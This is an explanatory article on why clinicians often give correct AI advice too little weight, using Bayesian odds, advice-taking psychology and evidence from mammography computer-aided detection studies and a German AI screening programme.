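# When clinicians discount correct AI advice and assisted doctors do worse than the AI alone

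## How a doctor's judgement and an AI's should be combined

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can estimate, from an X-ray or case notes, how likely a patient is to have a particular disease. Usually the AI advises and a doctor decides. The tools that US regulators approve mostly play this supporting role, as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues note in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A doctor and an AI together often fail to do better than either would alone, although the doctor is meant to catch the AI's mistakes and add information it lacks. Doctors may move only part of the way towards accurate advice, or combine it badly with what they already know, and their answers can then be less accurate than the AI's own.

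Take an invented patient. A doctor reads the X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 20%. An AI with a good record gives 80%. The doctor looks again and settles on 35%. Psychologists describe such a shift by the weight on advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (35 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.25

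A weight of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it outright. A weight of 0.25 may reflect stubbornness, but the weight only measures how far she moved towards the advice. How far she should have moved depends on how good the AI's evidence is, how much of it she had already taken in from the same X-ray, and what else she knows about the patient.

### Three arms and two claims

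A full study of the question has three arms. "AI alone" is the system's output, used unchanged. The "unassisted doctor" decides without seeing that output, and the "assisted doctor" sees it before deciding.

A study can show that assisted doctors beat unassisted doctors without testing whether they beat the AI alone, or vice versa. Suppose that out of 100 cases unassisted doctors get 74 right, assisted doctors 80 and the AI alone 88. A trial that compared only the two groups of doctors would correctly report a gain of six cases, but it wouldn't show that eight more patients would have had the right diagnosis if the AI's answers had been used unchanged. If unassisted doctors instead get 88 right, the AI 80 and assisted doctors 84, then assisted doctors beat the AI but get four fewer cases right than they would have without its advice.

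Researchers use "complementarity" only when doctor and AI together beat the better of the two alone. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use "augmentation" for the weaker result in which assistance improves on the unassisted human, and "impairment" when it makes the human worse. The 74/80/88 example shows augmentation without complementarity, because the assisted doctor does better than the unassisted doctor but worse than the AI alone.

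A doctor who knew exactly how good the AI was, and who combined its judgement with her own correctly, could not do worse on average than either alone, since she could always copy the AI or ignore it. The optimal combination is the accuracy she would reach. So when assisted doctors do worse than the AI alone, they have combined the two judgements badly. They may be reasoning poorly, or they may be reasoning well from a mistaken belief about how good the AI is. Agarwal and colleagues leave open which of the two explains the errors they measure.

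### Two measures of accuracy

Counting correct diagnoses requires a cut-off, a probability above which the answer becomes "disease". Many studies therefore also report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no cut-off. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease is given a higher probability of disease than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

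The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. An AI that halved all its probabilities would keep the same AUC, although its 80% would become 40%. An AI is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often patients turn out to have the disease, so that about 80% of the patients it gives 80% have it. An AI that gave every patient the average rate of the disease would have perfect calibration, but its AUC would be 0.5 and it would be useless for telling patients apart. A doctor who wants to combine an AI's 80% with her own 20% needs the AI to rank patients well, and she also needs to know how often patients given 80% have the disease.

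### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule for combining evidence is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A 75% chance is odds of 3. In this form Bayes' rule is one multiplication:

odds after the advice = odds before the advice × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the AI gives this reading to patients with the disease than to patients without it. If the AI is calibrated, you can calculate the ratio from the reading and how common the disease is. Suppose a quarter of the patients who get this kind of X-ray have the disease, so the odds before anyone looks at the image are 1/3. The AI's reading of 80% corresponds to odds of 4, which is 12 times higher, so the likelihood ratio is 12.

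The doctor's odds were 0.25. If her evidence and the AI's are independent, the combined odds are 0.25 × 12 = 3, a probability of 75%. She should have moved her estimate almost all the way to the AI's.

Now suppose she gives the AI's evidence half the weight it deserves. In the model Agarwal and colleagues use, this means raising the likelihood ratio to the power 0.5. The square root of 12 is about 3.5, so the combined odds are about 0.87 and the probability is about 46%. If she treats patients above 50%, she won't treat this one, though both the AI alone and the correct combination would have led to treatment. The doctor who stopped at 35% gave the evidence even less weight, equivalent to a power of about 0.31.

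| What the doctor does with the AI's evidence | Final odds | Final probability | Weight on advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores it | 0.25 | 20% | 0 |
| Raises it to the power 0.31 | 0.54 | 35% | 0.25 |
| Raises it to the power 0.5 | 0.87 | 46% | 0.44 |
| Gives it full credit | 3 | 75% | 0.92 |
| Adopts the AI's figure and drops her own | 4 | 80% | 1 |

The 50% threshold assumes that a false alarm and a missed disease are equally bad. In general, a doctor should treat when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss were three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would drop to 25%, and she would treat the patient whether her estimate was 35%, 46% or 75%. Discounting the AI's advice harms a patient only when it leaves the doctor's estimate on the wrong side of the threshold.

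Agarwal and colleagues write the whole model in logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum, and give each source its own exponent:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(doctor's own odds)

A doctor who combines the evidence correctly has exponents b and d both equal to 1. If b is smaller than d, she gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to her own, which is called automation neglect. If b is larger than d, she gives it too much, which is called automation bias. If b and d are equal but below 1, she favours neither source but gives both too little weight, so her estimates are too close to even odds.

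Another error, unrelated to the exponents, is to count the same evidence twice. The multiplication is valid only if the likelihood ratio measures what the AI adds to what the doctor has already seen. The doctor and the AI usually look at the same image, so if a shadow on the lung has raised both estimates, multiplying them counts the shadow twice. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "signal dependence neglect" for treating the AI's evidence as independent when both judgements rest partly on the same information.

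A second invented patient shows the harm in treating the doctor's and the AI's estimates as independent when they rest on the same evidence. The disease is again present in a quarter of such patients. The doctor sees a shadow and says 60%. The AI bases its estimate on the same shadow alone and also gives 60%. Since the AI has added no new evidence, the right answer is still 60%. A doctor who treats the two estimates as independent multiplies her odds of 1.5 by a likelihood ratio of 4.5, gets 6.75, and believes that the chance is 87%. If the treatment is risky enough to be worth giving only above 80%, she now gives a treatment that she would have withheld without the AI.

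Double-counting can do more harm than underweighting the AI. A doctor who only underweights the AI ends up somewhere between her own estimate and the correct one. She can't cross the treatment threshold unless the correct estimate lies across it too, so the advice either improves her decision or leaves it unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues prove that assistance still raises the quality of diagnosis when automation neglect is the only mistake. She may nevertheless do worse than the AI alone. A doctor who double-counts can do worse than both the AI alone and an unassisted doctor.

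The mistakes can also partly cancel. If the double-counting doctor with the 60% patient also took the square root of the AI's likelihood ratio, she would arrive at 76%. That is still too high but below the 80% line, so her decision would be right. Persuading her to trust the AI more without correcting the double-counting would make her do worse in this case.

### When discounting is right

Giving advice little weight is correct in several situations, most obviously when the AI is weak, meaning that its likelihood ratio is near 1. An AI's reading can look decisive even then. If 65% of the people who have the first patient's X-ray had the disease, instead of a quarter, an AI reading of 80% would be only slightly above the starting rate. It would raise the odds only about 2.2 times, and the doctor's 35% would be exactly right.

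Advice also deserves little weight when it repeats what the doctor has already seen. Amin and colleagues centre their theory on this overlap. They split the effect of assistance into the value the AI's information would add if used perfectly and a penalty for how people actually use it. Assistance does harm when the penalty is larger. Overlap reduces the value, and it also makes double-counting more harmful for a doctor who always treats the AI's evidence as independent. In their model, such a doctor gains from even a weak AI if the overlap is small. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes her worse and only a strong one helps. When overlap is high, the best performer is always either the doctor alone or the AI alone. In all these cases, the AI alone eventually does best as it improves, but this result rests on the strong assumption that doctors never get better at using the advice.

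The doctor also has contextual information that the AI lacks. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an opacity, a pale patch on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. It is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely without one. An AI that has only the image can't make this distinction.

Strong context produces a low weight on advice even in a doctor who gives the AI full credit. Suppose that the history makes the disease very unlikely and she starts at 2%. Multiplying her odds by the same likelihood ratio of 12 brings her to about 20%. The AI said 80%, so her weight on advice is only about 0.23, slightly lower than that of the doctor who stopped at 35%, and she has made no mistake at all. (This assumes that the 2% is warranted. An overconfident doctor would produce the same numbers.)

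Telling whether a doctor discounted the AI too much requires many cases and a reliable record of who had the disease. One would collect all the cases in which the doctor, working alone, put the chance of disease at about 20% and the AI's estimate was about 80%, and count how many of those patients were ill. If 75% were ill, doctors who settle on 35% are making an error, but if 35% were, they are right. Agarwal and colleagues did a more elaborate version of this with practising radiologists, and found both automation neglect and signal dependence neglect.

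### How people weigh advice in general

Psychologists were measuring how much weight people give to advice well before AI gave much of it. In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant (the judge) estimates some quantity, sees another person's estimate, and may then revise. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies of this kind and a fourth on what people would pay for advice. Participants gave the advice less weight than their own opinion, which Yaniv and Kleinberger call egocentric discounting. They did so even in the first study, where they saw the correct answer after each question and could track the adviser's accuracy. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) reports that participants could tell good advice from poor but discounted both.

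In Yaniv's first experiment, 30 students dated 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw an estimate drawn at random from those of earlier participants and answered again, with a bonus for accuracy. The mean weight on advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. The advisers' estimates were, if anything, slightly more accurate than the students' first answers, off by about 50 years on average compared with 56. Using the true dates, Yaniv calculated that the best average weight was 0.44.

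The discounting barely reduced the students' accuracy, though. Using the advice, even at a discount, cut their average error from 56 years to 45. Adding the missing 0.17 to every weight would have cut the remaining error by only another 3 to 6%, which was not statistically significant. A slightly wrong weight makes an estimated date only slightly worse. I would not assume the same of diagnosis, where giving advice slightly too little weight can leave a patient on the wrong side of a treatment threshold.

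The standard of comparison also changes when the estimates are probabilities based on separate evidence. Splitting the difference is sensible for two equally good guesses at a date, so a weight of about 0.5 is right, but the correct probability can lie beyond both estimates. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, and the doctor and the AI each have independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20. Either piece of evidence alone would put the chance of disease at about 17%, but together they justify about 80%. Amin and colleagues use a rare disease of this sort to show how two sources that are too weak to trigger treatment separately can do so jointly. A doctor who averaged the two estimates would stay at 17% and miss the case for treatment.

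Yaniv also found that students who knew more discounted advice more, giving it a mean weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 among those who knew less. In a second experiment, the better-informed students gave advice a weight of 0.33 when it was near their own answer and 0.17 when it was far from it. If doctors do the same, they will discount the AI's advice most when they disagree with it most, which is when the advice could change a decision.

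It helps somewhat to know that the adviser has a better view. In *Seeing Things Differently*, Kumar, Tham and Steyvers asked people to estimate the number of objects in a jar and showed them the angle from which their adviser had seen it. Participants gave more weight to advisers with the better angle, but still less than the optimal amount. The average weight was about 0.39 for human advisers and 0.46 to 0.49 when the same kind of human estimate was labelled as coming from an AI. Algorithm aversion (a reluctance to use algorithms after seeing them err) would suggest the opposite.

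In *Social information use and social information waste*, Morin, Jacquet and colleagues tabulated 40 advice experiments. In every one, participants gave the advice a weight below 0.5 in at least one condition. The researchers were collecting studies that document this underweighting, so the unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems, and they do not present the count as quantitative proof.

Researchers have not settled why people discount advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger proposed that people have access to the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the adviser's. This fits the finding that better-informed people discount advice more, since they have more reasons to recall. It also seems to fit an AI that gives a probability without an argument. But Morin and colleagues cite experiments in which people favoured someone else's estimate when it was falsely labelled as their own,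 even though they had no private reasons for it. These experiments also count against anchoring, the pull of whatever number comes first, as an explanation, because the label alone was enough to produce the effect.

*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023), which covers 143 studies, includes other possible reasons why people discount advice. People may not appreciate how much combining independent opinions helps. They may also resent advice they did not ask for, expect to regret changing their minds if it turns out badly, or fear looking incompetent. Some of these reasons seem to apply more to a doctor with a professional reputation than to a student guessing dates. Morin and colleagues conclude that no single cause accounts for all the results.

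The review by Kämmer and colleagues also gives a reason to be cautious about applying any of this to the clinic. People discount advice less when they choose between two options than when they estimate a quantity, and they end up closer to the advice if they have not first committed to an estimate. Neither of the conditions that produce the strongest discounting applies to a doctor who sees the AI's output before forming an opinion and then only has to decide whether to order another test.

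## Correct computer prompts dismissed by mammogram readers

Radiologists who read mammograms with computer help in the 2000s had to form an opinion first. In breast screening, women without symptoms have X-rays of both breasts, usually from two angles each, and radiologists recall women for further tests if their images look suspicious. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software searched each image for patterns typical of cancer and placed a mark, or prompt, on the places it scored as suspicious. US regulators first approved such software in 1998, and by 2016 more than 92% of American facilities that offered digital mammography used it (Branch, Williams and colleagues, 2022, *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*).

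The radiologist first read the images without the marks and noted anything that worried her. She then switched the marks on, went back to each marked spot and decided whether to add it to her findings. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (Nover, Jagtap and colleagues, 2009) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration required this order. Radiologists were not supposed to drop a finding of their own because the software had left it unmarked, so the software was meant only to add recalls.

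Researchers can count how often a correct mark changed the reader's mind, but they can't calculate the weight on advice from the previous section because a mark isn't an estimate.

### Cancers that radiologists had already missed once

The best-known count of dismissed correct prompts comes from a University of Chicago study. *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012) used 300 mammogram examinations on film. In 66, a radiologist had missed a cancer in ordinary practice. The other 234 had been read as normal, and the women stayed free of cancer for at least two years. Eight radiologists read all 300 with and without CAD. For each suspicious lesion, they recorded its location, a standard category of suspicion and how confident they were that the woman should be called back.

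With the marks, the readers' sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) rose by 9.9% and their recall rate by 12.1%, both statistically significant increases. Their overall score, roughly the chance that a reader rates a real cancer as more suspicious than anything she marks on a healthy woman's images, rose from 0.641 to 0.659. The confidence interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 0.036. So the marks clearly made readers recall more women, but it is less certain that they made readers better at telling cancer from normal tissue.

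The percentages are relative increases. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, a report on Nishikawa's 2006 presentation of the study, has the underlying figures. Sensitivity rose from 58% to 64%, a gain of six percentage points, and the number of healthy women recalled rose from 76 to 85 out of 234.

On average, the readers ignored 71% of the correct prompts. Judging from the underlying figures, this appears to count only correct marks on cancers the reader had not already found herself. The set contained 69 cancers, since a few women had more than one, so a six-point gain in sensitivity is about four cancers per reader. If those four were the 29% of marks she accepted, the software had marked about 14 cancers she had missed, and she rejected ten of them. Accepting all 14 would have raised her sensitivity to nearly 80%. These counts are estimates worked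 out from rounded figures.

Some summaries misstate the result. According to the summary of Nishikawa and colleagues on PSNet, a US government site about patient safety, radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of the system's prompts. This leaves out the word "correct", which matters because the software also placed about 600 false prompts on the 300 examinations, roughly two on each. A reader who ignored only two-thirds of those would have accepted about 200 of them.

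The readers rejected nearly all the false marks. The mammograms of the 234 healthy women had perhaps 470 of them, which led to nine extra recalls. The readers therefore acted on about 2% of the false marks, compared with 29% of the correct ones, so they were about 15 times as likely to accept a mark on a cancer as a mark on healthy tissue. They could tell the two apart quite well, but they needed a lot of convincing before they changed their minds.

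Readers were twice as likely to reject a correct mark when the cancer was visible in both views but the software had marked it in only one, according to Diagnostic Imaging. This may be partly because these cancers are often subtle, and readers would dismiss subtle cancers more often anyway. But readers may also mistakenly take the missing second mark as a sign that the lesion is harmless. At the same meeting, Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist in Rochester, New York, reported that 65% of masses in a study of another CAD system had a mark in only one view. For a mass, then, the absence of a second mark was poor evidence against cancer.

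### Why dismissal is usually right

Two-thirds or more of correct marks is a lot to throw away, and yet almost every individual dismissal is correct. Take an illustrative group of 1,000 women, five of whom have breast cancer. Suppose that the software marks four of the five cancers, once each, and also places two false marks on every examination:

| | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Women screened | 1,000 |
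| Cancers | 5 |
| Correct marks | 4 |
| False marks | 2,000 |
| Share of marks that are on a cancer | 4 in 2,004, or about 1 in 500 |

A reader who dismissed every mark without a glance would be right 99.8% of the time.

Useful marks are even rarer than correct ones, because the reader will have found most of the cancers before she switches the marks on. Nishikawa uses a rate of four cancers per 1,000 women, of which a radiologist may miss one (Yeager, 2012, *In CAD We Trust?*). There is then only one mark that could reveal a missed cancer for every 2,000 false marks. The British readers studied in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) averaged more than 5,000 mammograms a year. At that rate, a reader would see about 10,000 false marks a year and perhaps five useful ones.

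Dismissing those few marks defeats the software's purpose. If the reader in the illustration finds four of the five cancers herself and dismisses the software's mark on the fifth, she misses 20% of the cancers she could have found. She won't learn of the mistake until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening, months or years later, whereas false marks annoy her at every examination. Nishikawa suggested that clinics review their missed cancers and check which ones the software had marked, so that radiologists would also see the correct marks they had dismissed.

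Accepting marks more freely also leads readers to recall more healthy women. If the Chicago readers had treated the marks on 1,000 ordinary screening examinations as they did in the experiment, they would have recalled about 40 more healthy women and found the one missed cancer less than a third of the time. Readers have good reason to be stricter in a clinic than in the experiment, where nobody's health was at stake and more than a fifth of the examinations contained a cancer.

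In an early clinical study, *Screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2001), Freer and Ulissey followed 12,860 women at a community breast centre in Texas, where radiologists read each mammogram before and after seeing the marks made by computer-aided detection (CAD). The radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks, a figure that Nover and colleagues cite to show how many decisions CAD leaves to the radiologist. This figure is not directly comparable with the 71% from Chicago because it is a share of all marks, nearly all of which were false.

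That figure may be too low. AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can't escape CAD-enhanced mammography*, an account of Freer's first presentation of the results, gives an average of 2.8 marks per woman, or about 36,000 in all. The software marked 40 of the 49 cancers found in the study. Even if it marked all 40 in both views, only about 1 mark in 450 was on a cancer, and a perfect reader would have rejected the other 99.8%.

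The 97.4% also does not measure how many correct marks the radiologists wrongly dismissed. Of the 49 cancers, the radiologists alone found nine, the radiologists and the software both found 32, and the radiologists recognized the other eight only after the software marked them. A cancer that the software marked but the radiologist dismissed would not have led to a biopsy, so it would not have been counted among the 49. Nishikawa and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with cancers already known to be present.

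The Texas figures can show the standard that radiologists applied. Before seeing the marks, they recalled 6.5% of the women, about 840, and found 41 cancers, or one for every 20 recalls. The marks raised the recall rate to 7.7%, adding about 150 women and eight cancers, or one for every 19 additional recalls. On average, the radiologists seem to have held marked spots to the same standard as spots they had noticed themselves, which is hard to call unreasonable discounting.

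The gain of eight cancers may overstate the software's benefit. Many of the early cancers that only the software caught were small clusters of microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that CAD is good at finding. When Freer presented the results, Nishikawa objected that the radiologists may have tended to overlook such specks because they knew the software would catch them. Later and larger studies were less favourable. Yeager describes a 2011 study of 1.6 million film mammograms from nearly 685,000 women, in which CAD increased false alarms without improving the detection of cancer. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of computer-aided detection systems on radiologist accuracy with digital mammography*, tested the software on digital images and found an AUC of 0.71 without the marks and 0.72 with them. The radiologists rarely changed a decision after seeing the marks.

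### What radiologists think a mark means

If radiologists dismiss marks because they know how rarely a mark is right, they should be able to estimate how likely cancer is when the software flags an image. Branch and colleagues tested this with 28 radiologists at the 2018 and 2019 annual meetings of the Radiological Society of North America. A screen showed them how common cancer was in a group of women (0.5% or 5%), how often an imaginary CAD system caught a cancer (95% or 100%), how often it raised a false alarm (from 5% to 95%), and whether it had called a mammogram positive or negative. They then used a slider to estimate the probability of cancer, without seeing any mammogram or marks.

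Bayes' rule gives the probability that a woman flagged by the system has cancer. Suppose that 0.5% of women have cancer and that the system flags 95% of them, along with 5% of healthy women. A flagged woman then has about a 9% chance of having cancer. If the system instead flags half of healthy women, her chance is about 1%.

On average, the radiologists overestimated the chance of cancer by 30 percentage points, and their answers varied widely. The prevalence of cancer had no significant effect on their estimates. They took the false-alarm rate into account when the system's result was positive but not when it was negative. When a system that never missed a cancer called a woman's mammogram negative, her chance of cancer was zero, but some radiologists still gave a higher figure. In a second experiment, 25 people from outside medicine made similar but somewhat larger errors. When these participants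 had to decide whether to recall women, they recalled some whose chance of cancer was zero.

In the abstract, radiologists in this experiment put too much faith in a positive result, whereas those in Chicago, with a mammogram in front of them, rejected most of the marks that could have helped. Both findings can be true, because a radiologist who has dismissed thousands of false marks has learned how rare correct ones are, even if she can't calculate it from percentages on a screen. She can also overrule the software based on her own reading of the image. Only three of the experiment's 28 participants specialised in mammography, so most had less of that experience. The experiment does show that poor arithmetic alone can't explain why readers dismiss marks, since the errors it found would lead them to accept too many.

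The presence of a prompt somewhere on a mammogram also means little. In the British study, Gilbert and colleagues found at least one prompt on 64% of the normal examinations and on 65% of those from women with cancer. (Many of these cancers were found only years later, and there may have been little to see at the time.) The likelihood ratio was therefore almost exactly 1, so knowing that a woman had a prompt barely changed the odds that she had cancer. All the useful information was in the prompt's location and the tissue it marked.

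### When the mark carries a degree of suspicion

Gilbert and colleagues were mainly interested in a newer version of the software, which drew larger prompts where it found stronger evidence of cancer. Eight readers at two British centres examined about 10,000 mammograms from 1996, viewing each first without the prompts and then with them. The researchers knew which women had since developed cancer. Before the study, the readers trained for two months on sets of examinations in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%, so that they would learn to dismiss prompts when cancer was rare.

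When a prompt lay on the cancer, readers recalled the woman in 97 of 119 cases. They dismissed the other 22 correct prompts, or 18%, compared with 71% in Chicago. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of cancers. Radiologists had already detected 80 of the 119 at the original screening in 1996, and the new readers would have noticed many of those before they saw a prompt. The other 39, which the original radiologists had not detected, were closer to the Chicago cases. If all 22 dismissals were among those 39, the readers dismissed 56% of the correct prompts on them, so the true figure is at most 56%.

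Readers seemed more likely to recall women with cancerous masses when the computer's prompt was large. They recalled 49 of 52 women with large prompts (94%) and 17 of 24 with small ones (71%). Among women whose cancer appeared as microcalcifications, they recalled a slightly smaller proportion of those with large prompts, but that difference could easily be chance. Readers also recalled healthy women more often when the prompt was large (10% compared with 5% for masses, and 5 of 11 compared with 2 of 72 for microcalcifications).

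The software drew large prompts on lesions that looked more like cancer, and those lesions would have looked more like cancer to the readers too. Readers may therefore have given large prompts more weight because the size indicated the software's confidence, because of how the lesions looked, or both. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. To do so, readers would have to go through the same images again with prompts of a single size. The team found no correlation between prompt size and tumour size, so tumour size doesn't explain the result, but other features of the lesions' appearance still could.

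AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?* reports Gilbert's analysis of 201 cancers from a later British trial. Readers recalled 160 of the women and ignored correct marks in 16 of the other 41 cases. The size and number of the marks made no difference, but readers were more likely to ignore marks on cancers that looked subtle, which made up 31 of the lesions and 12 of the 16 ignored cases. They also ignored correct marks on four of seven parenchymal distortions, where the normal pattern of breast tissue is pulled out of shape without a distinct lump.

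### Overlooking a lesion and misjudging it

Researchers can use eye-tracking to tell whether a radiologist missed a cancer because she never looked at it or because she looked and thought it was harmless. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes how Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and their colleagues divided these errors into three kinds. In a search error, the eyes never land on the target. In a recognition error, they land on it for less than about half a second. In a decision error, the radiologist studies the spot at length but still doesn't report it.

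*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that in Kundel and Nodine's early work on chest X-rays, about 30% of misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. Wolfe puts the three at roughly equal shares across several kinds of image, including mammograms. The time limits used to classify these errors are a convention, and a long look at a lesion doesn't prove that the radiologist consciously considered it. But by either set of figures, radiologists had looked at most of the abnormalities they missed.

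A prompt can correct a search error by sending the reader to the right place, and it can probably correct many recognition errors by making her look again for longer. It helps much less with a decision error, because she has already examined the spot and a plain mark gives her no new reason to think it is cancer. If she looks at a marked spot she had overlooked and dismisses it, her search error becomes a decision error. So if the Chicago readers did look at each marked spot, the dismissed 71% were all decision errors by the end, whatever they had been at the start.

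People who worked with CAD disagreed about whether a mark was supposed to do more than direct the reader's attention. Eugenio Alberdi of City University London thought it should get the reader to look at a feature, and should not count as evidence of cancer. But in an experiment with 50 British readers, he and his colleagues found that a mark also made readers more suspicious of the lesion underneath. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* reports that a radiologist in the audience at his 2008 presentation replied, "That is exactly what CAD is for." By the previous section's reasoning, the radiologist had a point. If the software marks cancers more often than harmless spots that look the same to the reader, its mark is evidence, and a reader who uses it only to decide where to look ignores some of that evidence. How much depends on what the software detects that she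 can't, which neither side could quantify.

Requiring readers to look at the mammogram before seeing the software's marks may have made decision errors harder to reverse. Destounis reviewed 60 cancers that were visible in retrospect on earlier mammograms, 24 of which the software had marked at the time. In AuntMinnie's *Ignoring breast CAD detections cuts sensitivity* (2009), she explains that novices tend to believe the marks, while experts have made up their minds before the marks appear. This fits Yaniv's finding that better-informed people discount advice more, and the wider finding that people change their answers less once they have committed to one. Destounis also says that a radiologist distracted by a harmless cyst in one breast may give too little thought to a mark in the other. Her account is a clinician's impression, and her study did not compare reading before seeing the marks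 with reading after.

Reading the mammogram before seeing the prompts does protect against a different danger, that the reader stops looking where there is no mark. Alberdi's group found that readers were less likely to recall a woman when the software had placed no prompts. More recent AI has not removed the problem. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support, but they also spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which is efficient if the AI has marked the right areas.

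*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, published by AuntMinnie in July 2026, describes an experiment by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial system. On the 14 examinations where the AI missed the cancer, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 where it marked healthy tissue, specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. Both changes mean fewer recalls, so part of the effect could be a general shift between the two rounds. The readers' eye movements hardly changed. On the cancers that the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and each lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Such small differences, averaged over whole examinations, could hide a neglected lesion, but they are also what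 one would expect if the readers looked almost as carefully as before and took the missing mark as a sign that nothing was wrong.

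## AI alerts after a normal reading in breast screening

Newer screening software can limit its alerts to examinations where a radiologist seems most likely to have missed something. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a German programme in which an alert appeared only when a radiologist had just called an examination normal and the AI rated it highly suspicious. This happened in fewer than 1 in 100 examinations, whereas the older software placed about two false marks per examination.

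In the study, known as PRAIM, 119 radiologists screened 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In Germany, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior radiologist at a consensus conference and decide whether to recall her. For each examination, the radiologists in PRAIM chose between their usual viewing software and an AI viewer from the company Vara. Eisemann and colleagues counted an examination as AI-supported if at least one reader used the AI viewer. This was the case for 260,739 women, and for most of them only one reader used it.

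The AI viewer put a "normal" tag on the examinations that the AI rated least suspicious, about 57% of the total. Radiologists saw the tag in their worklist before opening the images. A second feature, the "safety net", covered the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist read these examinations without help, and if she called one normal, the viewer outlined the suspicious region and prompted her to accept or reject the alert. The viewer gave no advice on the remaining examinations.

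### What radiologists did with the alerts

In the AI-supported group, 3,959 examinations crossed the safety net's threshold. Radiologists had evidently already called 1,726 of them suspicious, so the viewer showed 2,233 alerts. The radiologists accepted 1,077 of these (48%) and rejected 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so at least 9% of all alerts were for women with cancer. The radiologists seem to have taken the alerts seriously, since they spent a median of 99 seconds on these examinations, compared with 16 on those tagged normal. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other reader might have caught some of them.

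Whether radiologists were wrong to reject the other 1,156 alerts depends on how many of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues did not know, but planned to find out from two to three years of follow-up. Across the study, radiologists found cancer in about 6 women per 1,000. If the rate was the same among the women whose alerts were rejected, about seven of them had cancer, and the radiologists had separated the useful alerts from the useless ones almost perfectly. If the rate was 5%, about 58 had cancer, more than a fifth of all the cancers flagged by the alerts. Roughly 5% of consensus conferences in the AI-supported group ended in a cancer diagnosis, so in that case radiologists would have been rejecting alerts that were as likely to be right as the suspicions they routinely referred to conference themselves.

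Even complete follow-up data would need careful interpretation. A cancer that appears two years later may have been invisible at the time of the alert, or may have grown in a part of the breast that the AI had not marked. On the other hand, some rejected alerts may have marked slow-growing disease that would never have caused symptoms, and a radiologist who ignored such an alert may have spared the woman unnecessary treatment.

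Readers also flagged examinations that the AI had tagged "normal". In the AI-supported group, 8,032 of these examinations went to a consensus conference, in some cases because of a reader who could not see the tag. The conferences led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. About 1 in 95 of those recalls found a cancer, compared with more than 1 in 3 recalls after an accepted alert. Following the tag every time would have spared nearly 1,900 healthy women a recall but missed 20 cancers.

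The tag may also have made readers less careful. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged examinations in the AI-supported group and 2.3 in the control group, where the AI had assigned the same tags but neither reader used the AI viewer for the final report. This evidence is weak because it rests on only 45 such cancers in all.

### Where the 17.6% comes from

Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The raw rates were 6.4 with AI support and 6.0 without it, a difference of about 8%, so more than half of the estimated gain comes from statistical adjustment.

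The results had to be adjusted because radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they chose a viewer. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer, which could list them one after another, and switched to their usual software for the rest. That software had a better zoom and made it easier to share annotations with colleagues at the consensus conference. As a result, the AI-supported group contained too many easy examinations and too few cancers. Eisemann and colleagues had not foreseen this and had to change their analysis plan. The new model adjusts for which radiologists read an examination and whether the AI had tagged it. It gives most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group.

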